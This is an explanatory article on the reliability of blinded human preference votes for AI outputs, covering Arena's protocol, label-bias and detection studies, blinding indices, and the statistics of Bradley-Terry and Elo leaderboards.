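# How reliable are blinded human preference judgments of AI outputs?

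## What a blinded preference judgment is and what reliability means

In a blinded preference judgment, a person says which of two AI outputs is better without knowing which system or person produced either. Developers and researchers collect very large numbers of these judgments to rank AI models and train new ones. Some claims that AI now matches human professionals are also based on them.

Suppose a reviewer, the person comparing the answers, types "How do I stop a nosebleed?" into a comparison site. Two answers appear side by side, labeled only Model A and Model B, with no company names. Answer A is a numbered list with a bold title that says to sit down, tilt the head back and pinch the nose. Answer B says in two plain sentences to lean forward, pinch the soft part of the nose for ten to fifteen minutes and breathe through the mouth. The reviewer presses one of four buttons, which *AI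 Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Only then does the reviewer learn which models wrote the answers. Hiding the names until then is called blinding, and it keeps the reviewer from rewarding a model for its reputation.

A single vote is weak evidence of which model is better, so analysts gather many votes across many pairs to rank models. They then fit a statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength number based on its wins and losses. Developers also use this kind of data for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first fit a "reward model" that predicts which of two answers a reviewer would choose, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted approval. If reviewers consistently make the same mistake, some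 model ends up in the wrong place in a ranking, and a chatbot trained on their votes learns to answer in ways that reflect the mistake.

### Why evaluators ask for a comparison

An evaluator could instead ask reviewers to score each output on its own, say from 1 to 10. But one reviewer's 7 may be another's 5, and a 7 given in January might not be a 7 in June. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that their voting site asks only which answer is better because they could not easily hold so many users to one grading rubric.

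The theory behind that choice is almost a century old. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, on measuring qualities for which no ruler exists, such as the excellence of a specimen of handwriting. He supposed that each specimen sets off some reaction in the observer. He called it the discriminal process and left open whether it was psychical, neural or chemical, since the law did not depend on the answer. The reaction to a given specimen varies from one occasion to the next. When two specimens differ greatly in quality, nearly every comparison goes the same way; when they are close, the comparisons split. The split therefore measures the distance:

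S₁ − S₂ = z × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the quality scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the reactions to each, and r is the correlation between those reactions. The value of z comes from a table of the normal distribution and depends only on the share of comparisons that the first specimen wins. An even split gives z = 0, so the two specimens have the same position on the scale. A 76% share gives about 0.71, and a 98% share gives about 2.05.

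The formula doesn't include a standard that the observer has to remember. Drawing on Thurstone, Chen and colleagues argue that choosing the better of two answers in view requires no remembered reference, while deciding whether an answer is good enough does. The four buttons mix both kinds of judgment. In their account, a reviewer has a quality threshold and presses "both are bad" if even the better answer seems to fall below it; a vote that names a winner goes to the answer of higher perceived quality. Among pairs of models whose versions never changed, they found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose over time, yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner stayed flat.

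This is good evidence that comparisons are more consistent than absolute verdicts, though consistent judgments can still be wrong. Comparisons also lose information. If both answers are dangerous, the reviewer must still pick a winner unless they can reject both, and deciding whether to reject both again requires judging the answers against a remembered standard.

### How Arena collects its votes

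The largest public collection of blind votes comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, traces it to a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023; it is now a company. A site of this type, where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, is an arena in the general sense as well. The current steps, as set out in Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) and in the original paper by Chiang and colleagues, run as follows:

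1. The visitor types a prompt of their own choosing. Arena sets no questions.
2. Arena picks two models and shows both answers without names.
3. The visitor compares them, and can keep chatting with the same two models if the first answers do not settle the matter.
4. The visitor votes.
5. Arena reveals both names and draws new models for the next prompt.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models' names are still hidden count towards the official rankings. In a separate mode called Side by Side, visitors pick the two models by name, and Arena keeps those votes for research. It also discards some blind votes. Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations that mentioned a model's or company's name, since these were no longer blind. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added a filter in September 2025 that removes votes from users whose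 voting patterns look statistically anomalous.

Reviewers use all four buttons. Chen and colleagues examined 1.8 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". The remaining votes, about 64%, named a winner.

Arena has since changed its protocol, which affects this mix. In March 2026 it began converting 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into battles between two randomly sampled models, and it has counted those votes since 12 May. Arena drops the cases where the visitor skips the vote, so every vote from this source has a winner. The prompts are also longer, harder, and more often about coding. Leaderboard scores from late 2026 are therefore based on somewhat different comparisons than scores from 2024.

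By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. On 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its Text Arena, the leaderboard for everyday chat. Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, claims more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly visitors across the whole platform in his letter *$100M in eight months*. The letter is undated, but on 29 June 2026 Constantin reported the revenue milestone it describes. She gives the number of side-by-side evaluations as only "more than 10 million", and neither source explains the difference. The Text Arena count is the safer figure because it is for a single leaderboard on a known date.

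The other main setting for blinded judgments is professional grading, in which a reviewer such as a lawyer or nurse receives a task brief and two finished pieces of work and says which is better. One of the two may come from a human expert, as in GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on tasks from many occupations. Professional graders did not choose the task but have the training to check the result, whereas Arena visitors know what they wanted from their question but may have asked it because they did not know the answer. Because experts must be paid, professional grading studies collect far fewer judgments.

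### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Reliability is how consistently the same comparison gets the same verdict. Inter-rater agreement measures this across different reviewers, and self-consistency measures it for the same reviewer at different times. Validity is how well the verdict reflects what the evaluator wants to measure, such as correctness or usefulness.

The nosebleed question shows that judgments can be perfectly reliable and still wrong. Ten reviewers who all grew up hearing that one tilts the head back compare the answers, and all ten vote for A. But B gave the better advice, because first-aid guidance is to lean forward, since tilting the head back sends blood down the throat. An eleventh reviewer with the same upbringing would not expose the error. It shows up only when the votes are checked against a reference answer, meaning a correct answer that someone has established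 independently of the vote.

These ten reviewers make a shared error, which pushes their verdicts in the same direction. Random error pushes verdicts in different directions. For example, one reviewer skims answer A, another presses the wrong button, and a third would have voted differently at another time of day. Extra votes cancel out random error but do not reduce shared error.

Collecting more votes reduces random error but does not remove bias. Suppose that reviewers who attended only to content would split evenly between two models, but one model's tidier layout wins it five extra votes in every hundred. With 100 votes, the expected result is 55% and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 10 percentage points, so a careful analyst would call it a draw. With 10,000 votes, the margin shrinks to about 1 point, and the same analyst would conclude that one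 model is clearly better, even though its five-point lead still comes entirely from layout.

Arena has collected 9.24 million votes on 427 models. Each vote compares two models, so the average model has appeared in about 43,000 votes. For a model that wins half its contests, the same formula gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point. This is somewhat optimistic because the formula treats votes as independent, and many come from the same people. In the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22%. Even so, shared error is the larger worry for a typical model on Arena.

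Whether something counts as an error depends on the claim. A preference for tidy layout is part of what the vote should measure if the claim is that people like one model's answers more, but it is a source of error if the claim is that the answers are more accurate. Thurstone wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the proportions in his law are "not proportions of 'correct' judgments" but "merely proportions of similar judgments". In a later introduction, in *The Measurement of Value*, he called the unit of measurement "frankly subjective" but noted that the method allows formal checks of internal consistency. For example, if A beats B by one distance and B beats C by another, the A-against-C votes should show roughly the sum of the two. Judges who share a false belief could pass every such check, so passing doesn't show that their judgments are accurate.

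A poem or a birthday message may have no reference answer, and the preference is arguably what one wants to know. Validity still depends on whose preference it is. One group of reviewers can share an error that another group would not make, as with the ten paramedics, who would have voted for B.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the percentage of comparisons on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It flatters them, because two people who press buttons at random will also agree some of the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

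κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In this formula, pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below that level.

Say that two reviewers each judge the same 100 pairs of answers, all from model X and model Y, with no option to call a tie:

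| | Second reviewer picks X | Second reviewer picks Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer picks X | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First reviewer picks Y | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 25 = 70 pairs, so pₒ is 0.70. Each picks X 60% of the time, so by chance they would both pick X in 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% of pairs and both pick Y in 0.40 × 0.40 = 16%, which makes pₑ 0.52. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375, which means that 70% agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

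Kappa also depends on how evenly matched the models are. If X were much the stronger model and both reviewers picked it 80 times out of 100, chance agreement would rise to 0.68, and the same 70% raw agreement would yield a kappa of only 0.06. The number of options matters too. With the vote shares that Chen and colleagues report for Arena's four buttons, and assuming that votes for a winner divide equally between A and B, two reviewers voting at random would agree only about 27% of the time. Raw agreement of 70% would then mean a kappa of about 0.59. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what choices the reviewers had and how lopsided the contests were. Kappa also corrects only for luck, so reviewers who share a mistaken belief will still score well.

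To produce a published score, someone selects pairs of outputs, reviewers read each pair and vote, and a statistical model turns the votes into a number. Developers who care about that number then tune their models to raise it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that some already have on Chatbot Arena. Random error comes mostly from the voting and shrinks as votes accumulate. Shared error can enter at any step, and tuning can enlarge it, because a developer who trains a model to raise the score also trains it towards the reviewers' shared mistakes.

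## What blinding hides and what reviewers can still guess

Arena hides model names so that reputation doesn't affect the verdict, but its visitors still know that both answers come from AI models and that the site ranks the models. Other studies also hide whether a person or an AI wrote an output, so that reviewers' feelings about AI in general don't affect their judgments, or hide what result the researchers hope for, so that reviewers can't favor it to please them.

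A study can hide which output came from the AI but still reveal which result its sponsor wants. Suppose a company tells a lawyer that it is testing an AI product and hands her two unlabeled contracts. She does not know which one the AI drafted, but she can guess that the company hopes she will prefer it.

The experiments below measure the effect of being told that a person or an AI wrote a text. They provide less evidence about the effect of brand names, such as whether a reviewer would favor an answer labeled Claude over the same answer labeled Grok.

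### How much a label changes the verdict

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, pairs of texts in which a person had written one and an AI model the other. Some reviewers saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw labels that the researchers had secretly swapped. The 16,200 judgments covered three kinds of writing. This is how often reviewers preferred the text that a person had really written:

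| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing an encyclopedia introduction | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarizing a news article | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Arguing for a position | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Labeling the texts correctly raised the human text's share by 15 or 16 percentage points. The abstract's figure of "over 30%" describes the same change relative to the starting share, since 64.8 is about a third more than 48.8. The texts were not responsible for the change, because reviewers chose the AI's rephrasing 35.2% of the time when it was labeled as AI and 68.4% of the time when it was labeled as human.

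Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found a smaller effect. Their 556 participants compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles, and picked the better match for each style. They chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. The gap between true and swapped labels is 13.7 points, compared with 32 to 37 points in Zhu and colleagues' data. This gives a Cohen's h of 0.28, where 0.2 is conventionally a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Queneau's literary prestige may account for some of the gap, because the labels named him as well as calling him human. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, but only on AI judges.

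Other researchers have asked people to rate a single text. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. People consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it. Raj told PsyPost, in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the writing sample was the same in every condition. Ratings dropped by an average of 6.2%, according to *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

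*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for crediting a story to an AI. In the experiment, 254 people each read one of two very short AI-written stories, presented with a human author's name, an AI's name or no author line. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 under the human name and 4.52 under the AI's. With about 80 people per label, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.44 points, so the result is compatible with no penalty and also with a 6% penalty (about 0.3 points). The label clearly changed how much effort readers thought a story had taken. They guessed 148 minutes for the "human" story and 6 for the "AI" one. Readers who disliked AI were also less willing to recommend a story credited to an AI, while those who liked AI showed little or no such reluctance.

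The two kinds of result are more compatible than they seem, because a label that lowers ratings by a few percent can shift forced choices by much more. Thurstone's law implies that when two texts are close in quality, a small change in how good either one seems changes many choices. Labels may also affect people's behavior less than their stated opinions. Abel reports an experiment with 654 participants in which an AI label lowered assessments of a story but left reading time and willingness to pay unchanged.

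### Who can recognize AI text

Hiding the label helps only if reviewers cannot work out the source themselves. In 2021, it seemed safe to assume they couldn't. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues asked 780 people to judge whether texts were written by a person or a machine. Participants were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, which is no better than chance. Brief training raised the GPT-3 figure to 55% at best.

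Ordinary readers are still bad at recognizing AI text. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts and found that readers could not distinguish the output of six families of AI models from human writing. Teaching experience helps only a little. In one study covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

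*Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a study in which the majority vote of five people who regularly used AI for writing misclassified only 1 of 300 nonfiction articles. The sample is tiny, but these five people resemble professional graders of AI outputs more closely than a random newspaper reader does. Detection rates from the general public therefore probably understate how much experienced graders can guess.

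The text of an answer contains clues to who wrote it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a single document and asked who wrote it, in *Frontier models need only one text*. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human documents. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, though no model managed more than 35% for the other eight developers tested. A human reviewer will miss much of what the models pick up, but can now paste a blinded answer into a chatbot and ask who wrote it.

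### How style gives the source away

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from filenames but did not change the outputs' style or content. They acknowledge that the outputs may still have been identifiable. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

When a model names itself, evaluators can easily search for the name and drop or edit the output, as Arena's keyword filter does for conversations. Habits of style are harder to handle, and they can suggest either an AI or a human author. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) suspected an AI behind comments that seemed too polished and a person behind typos and emotional language, even when the comments were labeled otherwise. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers also tend to take personal pronouns as a sign of a human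 author. If GDPval's graders did the same, em dashes could have lost OpenAI's models some votes, and first-person phrasing could have won Claude some. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would be a shared error if it did.

Even if only some graders recognize the AI's work, the result could change when a comparison is close. In Zhu and colleagues' study, a true label lowered the AI text's share by about 16 points. If one grader in five recognized the AI's work and reacted the same way, the AI's overall share would fall by about 3 points. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1's work was as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons, so a 3-point shift could move that figure past 50%. This only illustrates the possible scale, because professionals who spend an hour on each comparison may well be less swayed than paid crowd workers reading a paragraph.

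Wrong guesses about the source can bias judgments as much as right ones. *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, an essay in the newsletter Read Max, argues that readers in blind tests first decide which text sounds human and then prefer it. Its main example is a study of poetry in which readers identified the source correctly only 46.6% of the time. Scoring below chance suggests that they noticed a difference between human and AI poems but took it as a sign of the wrong source.

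The swapped-label experiments support part of this argument, since they show that a false belief about authorship can change a preference. Zhu and colleagues also asked their unlabeled group to guess the author before choosing, and found that guesses and choices were statistically related. But the preference may have influenced the guess, since people may assume that the text they like better came from a person.

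### Asking reviewers to guess

Evaluators can measure how well their blinding worked by asking reviewers who they think wrote each output. Medical researchers do this with patients who might have worked out whether they received the drug or a placebo. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare ways of scoring the answers. The one that Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004 is

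blinding index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all responses

where "all responses" includes "don't know". The index is 1 if every guess is right, −1 if every guess is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance.

Suppose 100 reviewers each read an AI-written report. When asked who wrote it, 60 say an AI, 25 say a person and 15 say they don't know. The index is (60 − 25) / 100 = 0.35. By rule of thumb, blinding has worked if the index is within 0.2 of zero, or within 0.3 on a more lenient standard. This study would fail both. But with only 100 responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.52. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call such cutoffs ad hoc and advise reporting the interval.

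Researchers need to calculate the index separately for AI and human outputs. In Clark and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment, reviewers called almost two-thirds of the texts human, whether a person or GPT-3 had written them. This gives an index of about 0.3 for the human texts and −0.3 for GPT-3's. Someone who saw only the 0.3 might think the blinding had partly failed, when reviewers were just guessing "human" more often for both kinds of text.

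This cannot happen when reviewers see one text of each kind and must say which is which, so a single index is enough for pairs. In Zhu and colleagues' unlabeled condition, 56.9% of guesses about the news summaries were right and 43.1% were wrong, which gives an index of 0.14. The index for the other two tasks was almost exactly zero.

The index has known weaknesses. It treats an even split between the two guesses as perfect blinding, but *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* objects that people may lean one way for reasons of their own, such as optimism. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* points out that some who answer "don't know" may have a hunch they are too cautious to share. A score of zero can also come from a group whose members all hold firm beliefs, half of them wrong. Evaluators should therefore check whether reviewers who guessed "AI" voted differently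 from those who guessed "human". They should ask for the guess after the verdict, because asking first prompts reviewers to think about authorship while they judge.

### What recent comparisons with professionals did

Some comparisons of AI with professionals have included this test. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues recalculated the results of a 2023 American trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by either an AI or a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound scans. Based on nearly 3,500 responses, the index was 0.07 for the AI's work and 0.09 for the sonographers', both close to random guessing. In *Doctor AI?*, a small pilot on questions from geriatric patients, the blinded clinician who rated the answers also tried to identify those written by ChatGPT, but one reviewer's guesses can't show much about how others would do.

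One prominent study was blinded with great care but doesn't report a guessing test in its main text or methods. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), an AI system and practicing audiologists (hearing specialists) held text consultations with the same simulated patients. Four other audiologists or colleagues from the same pool scored the transcripts against a 21-item list. The AI scored higher in all 58 cases, by an average of 1.35 points on a 5-point scale.

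Li and colleagues removed names, timestamps and other identifying details, standardized the formatting, and never showed a rater the AI and human versions of one case back to back. They didn't tell raters what share of the transcripts came from the AI, or tell the audiologists who held the consultations that they would be compared with an AI. Yet the AI's largest advantages were in practices such as giving patients a written plan and involving them in decisions. A rater who noticed that these were far more thorough in some transcripts than in others might have guessed that those transcripts came from the AI.

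Most of the label experiments suggest that recognizing the AI would have lowered its scores, in which case the true gap is larger than the measured one. But those experiments mostly tested members of the public on short texts, and a rater who admires AI might score it higher. Asking four people to guess the source of each transcript would have taken little effort and would have measured how often they could identify the AI.

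### The cost of making everything look the same

If style reveals the source, evaluators could remove the style. The mildest approach is to change only the presentation. In *ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis*, three surgeons rated answers shown in the same font and size, without model names. This changes the answers little, but it leaves their wording and structure, which may still reveal the source.

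In a stronger form of blinding, a person or another AI rewrites every output in one style. This hides more, but it also changes what reviewers are judging. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting lost mainly because of formatting errors. Rewriting would erase Claude's advantage and repair GPT-5's mistakes, though a client would care about both. The rewriter might also add or correct factual errors.

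Rewriting doesn't guarantee anonymity either. Desai and colleagues tested documents in which a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote, rewrote or polished the prose. Claude Fable 5.2 still recognized the ideas as human 99.3% of the time. Some of those documents had only light edits, so a thorough rewrite may hide more, but what an author chooses to say is still a clue.

How much evaluators should rewrite outputs before review depends on what they want to test. They can reasonably strip out the layout to test whether an AI's legal reasoning is sound. But if they want to know whether clients would rather receive the AI's finished memo, they should leave it unedited and measure how often reviewers guess its source. If the budget allows, they can have separate groups judge the original and rewritten versions of some pairs. If the winner changed, that would show that presentation, the source's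 identity or the rewriting itself had affected the result, and reviewers' guesses would help distinguish these causes.

### What blinding leaves untouched

Blinding does not change a reviewer's taste, attention or knowledge. When Clark and colleagues examined 150 of their reviewers' explanations, they found nearly twice as many comments about form, such as spelling and tone, as about content. In the poetry study, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), readers rated the AI's poems higher than human ones for rhythm and beauty. The researchers suspected that non-experts found the simpler AI poems easier to understand and mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. Blinding also did not prevent the ten reviewers from choosing the wrong advice on nosebleeds.

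## How votes become scores and what errors do to them

Reviewers still make some errors when they judge blind. How much those errors distort a published score depends on how votes are turned into scores and on whether reviewers err in the same direction.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard form about 91,000 possible pairs. Its 9.24 million votes average only about 100 per pair, and models from different years may never have met. Raw win rates would also flatter any model that happened to face weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, deals with both problems. It gives each AI model i a strength b_i and predicts every contest from the difference between two strengths:

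P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j)))

Equal strengths give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

An analyst starts with guessed strengths, uses the formula to calculate the probability of each recorded vote, and adjusts the strengths until the votes together are as probable as possible. This method is called maximum likelihood. Suppose A won 60 of 100 votes against B, and B won 60 of 100 against C. The fit puts A as far above B as B is above C, and predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even though no vote compared A with C.

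Only differences between models' strengths affect the predictions, so the analyst has to fix one model's score. Chatbot Arena set Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). Arena also shows pairs of closely matched models more often than lopsided pairs, so Chiang and colleagues gave more weight to votes on rarer pairs to keep the common ones from dominating the fit.

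Leaderboards usually stretch the strengths onto the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one model beats another with probability p, its lead in points is

lead = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

A 55% win rate is a lead of about 35 points, and a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. Leads that look large on a leaderboard can be small in use. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, report that on 4 May only 50 points separated Arena's first model from its fiftieth. By the formula, a visitor would prefer the first to the fiftieth about 57% of the time. (They give 53%, which doesn't fit the formula.)

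The basic model doesn't allow for ties, so analysts must choose how to handle them. Chatbot Arena counted each tie as half a win for both sides. Moondra and colleagues do the same but leave out "both are bad" votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French government's arena, uses only votes that named a winner. An AI model with 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses has a win rate of 55% and a lead of 35 points if ties count as half-wins, but a win rate of just over 56% and a lead of 44 points if ties are left out. Two leaderboards can therefore give different scores even if their reviewers voted identically.

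### Why Arena stopped using Elo updates

Arena still uses an Elo-like scale, but it no longer uses Elo's method. In chess, each game changes both players' ratings at once:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one vote counts. Because scores update after each vote, the order of the votes matters. Suppose K is 32, and two models start at 1,000 and each win one of two votes between them. The model that won first ends at 998.5 and the other at 1,001.5. A Bradley-Terry fit uses both votes at once and gives the models equal scores.

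Elo gives recent games more influence, which makes sense for chess players because their skill changes, but a fixed version of an AI model does not change. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that Elo scores never settle on the models' true strengths, whereas Bradley-Terry scores do as votes accumulate, provided that such strengths exist.

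University of Michigan researchers found that the Bradley-Terry fit was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, so a new model could look stronger than it was (University of Michigan, 2025). They also found that Elo rankings depended heavily on the user's settings. The public ranking code from LMArena (now Arena) includes a reweighting step for models with fewer votes, which can correct an imbalance but doesn't add the missing votes.

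### From a score to a rank

A leaderboard needs a margin of error for each score, which the bootstrap can estimate. From a file of 50,000 votes, a computer draws 50,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the scores from this sample and repeats the process, perhaps a thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of a model's scores is its 95% confidence interval.

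Resampling votes one at a time treats them as independent, which they often aren't. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a test of systems that parse documents, instead resampled whole pages 2,000 times, keeping each page's comparisons together. An arena could likewise resample whole users, so that all of a prolific voter's votes are included or left out together. Outsiders could not do this with the Arena data that Moondra and colleagues used, because it doesn't identify voters.

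Chiang and colleagues tried the bootstrap but chose the sandwich estimator, a formula that gave narrower intervals in large samples and doesn't require the Bradley-Terry formula to be exactly right. LMArena's later code also calculates intervals directly.

Arena turns these intervals into a "rank spread". A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own. Suppose P scores 1,500, Q 1,495 and R 1,480, each give or take 5 points. Q is second by score, but its spread runs from first to second because its interval overlaps P's. R's best and worst ranks are both third because its interval lies entirely below the other two.

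These intervals do not cover errors that reviewers share, or the advantage a developer gains by privately testing several versions and releasing the best.

### How many votes a claim needs

Before collecting votes, an evaluator can work out how many it would take to show that one model really is better. The usual standard accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equal models and asks for an 80% chance ("power") of detecting a real one. For a true win rate p, the number of decisive votes is roughly

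n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Lead on the Elo scale | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. If only 64% of votes pick a winner, as in Chatbot Arena's first 16 months, getting 780 decisive votes takes about 1,200 votes in total. A Bradley-Terry fit can work with fewer direct comparisons between two models because it also uses their results against other models, but only if its formula predicts those other results well.

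A professional grading study with 200 comparisons can detect a 60% win rate but will usually miss a 55% one. If such a study finds "no significant difference", the models may still differ enough to matter to a client who uses them every day.

### Careless votes shrink the gaps

Now suppose that 20% of reviewers press a button at random and the rest would choose the better model 70% of the time. Its observed win rate is

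0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66

If one in five votes is a coin flip, a model that would otherwise win 70% of decisive votes wins 66%, and its lead falls from 147 Elo points to 115. Coin flips pull every win rate towards 50% but not past it, so the better model still comes out ahead given enough votes. However, a true win rate of 55% now appears as 54%, and detecting it takes about 1,220 decisive votes instead of 780.

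Chiang and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. They asked two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, to fact-check and re-judge a sample of Arena battles. In battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, visitors preferred GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the time, while the experts preferred it 89.4% and 86.9% of the time. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, visitors preferred it 76.3% of the time and the experts 82.5% and 89.4%. Both groups favored GPT-4 Turbo, but the visitors' votes made its lead look smaller. If the experts were right, gaps of this size would appear if about a fifth to a quarter of visitors had voted at random. The gaps don't show that visitors did so, however. Chiang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, and different visitors may have made some of the same mistakes.

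Careless votes preserve the ranking only on average, and only if they affect all models alike. A strong model that gets more than its share of random votes could fall behind a slightly weaker one. When models are a few points apart, chance alone can also swap them. Huang and colleagues cite a case study by Zhao, Rush and Goyal in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

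### A shared bias can reverse the order

Replace the coin-flippers with reviewers who always choose the tidier answer. Model X has better content and would win 55% of careful votes, but model Y's answers are always tidier. If 20% of reviewers go by tidiness, X's win rate becomes

0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.44

X now trails by 42 points, whereas the same share of random bad votes would have reduced its lead only slightly. X would have to win more than 62.5% of the careful votes to stay ahead.

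As in the earlier layout example, more votes only make the wrong result look more certain. X would still come out ahead by luck about one time in ten with 100 votes, but less than once in 10,000 tries with 1,000. Analysts can try to remove a bias, as style control does with features such as length, but only if they have thought to measure it.

### How two votes changed the top model

Huang and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, asked how few votes they could delete from a leaderboard to change its leader. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, the answer was two. GPT-4-1106-preview was first and GPT-4-0125-preview second. The second-placed model had lost one vote to Vicuna-13B and another to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, both much weaker models. Deleting those two losses put it first. (Parts of the paper give the swap the other way round, but deleting a model's losses can only raise its score.)

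Trying every combination of votes was out of the question. There are more than 10^194 ways to choose just 0.1% of them. The researchers used a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.
2. Take a leading model and a close rival, and estimate how much the gap between them would change without each vote.
3. Delete the votes that do most to keep the current order.
4. Refit the scores on the remaining votes and check whether the order has changed.

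The estimate in the second step depends heavily on how surprising a vote is, which is measured by the difference between the result and the predicted probability. If a model had a 95% chance of winning and lost, the difference is 0.95. If it lost to an equally rated model, the difference is 0.5, and its score drops only about half as much. This explains why the search picked out two upsets. Because the researchers refit the scores at the end, any change of leader they report is real. But the method can miss cases where votes have little effect individually and a large effect together.

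Both upsets look like mistakes. One visitor asked how to make Python classes that install through pip, Python's package installer. Vicuna's answer was less detailed than GPT-4's and broke off mid-sentence. The other visitor asked for C++ projects for a student's CV, and StripedHyena suggested general AI projects that had little to do with C++. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as a judge, predicted that most users would prefer GPT-4's answer in both cases. In MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026), senior author Tamara Broderick suggests that the voters may have mis-clicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

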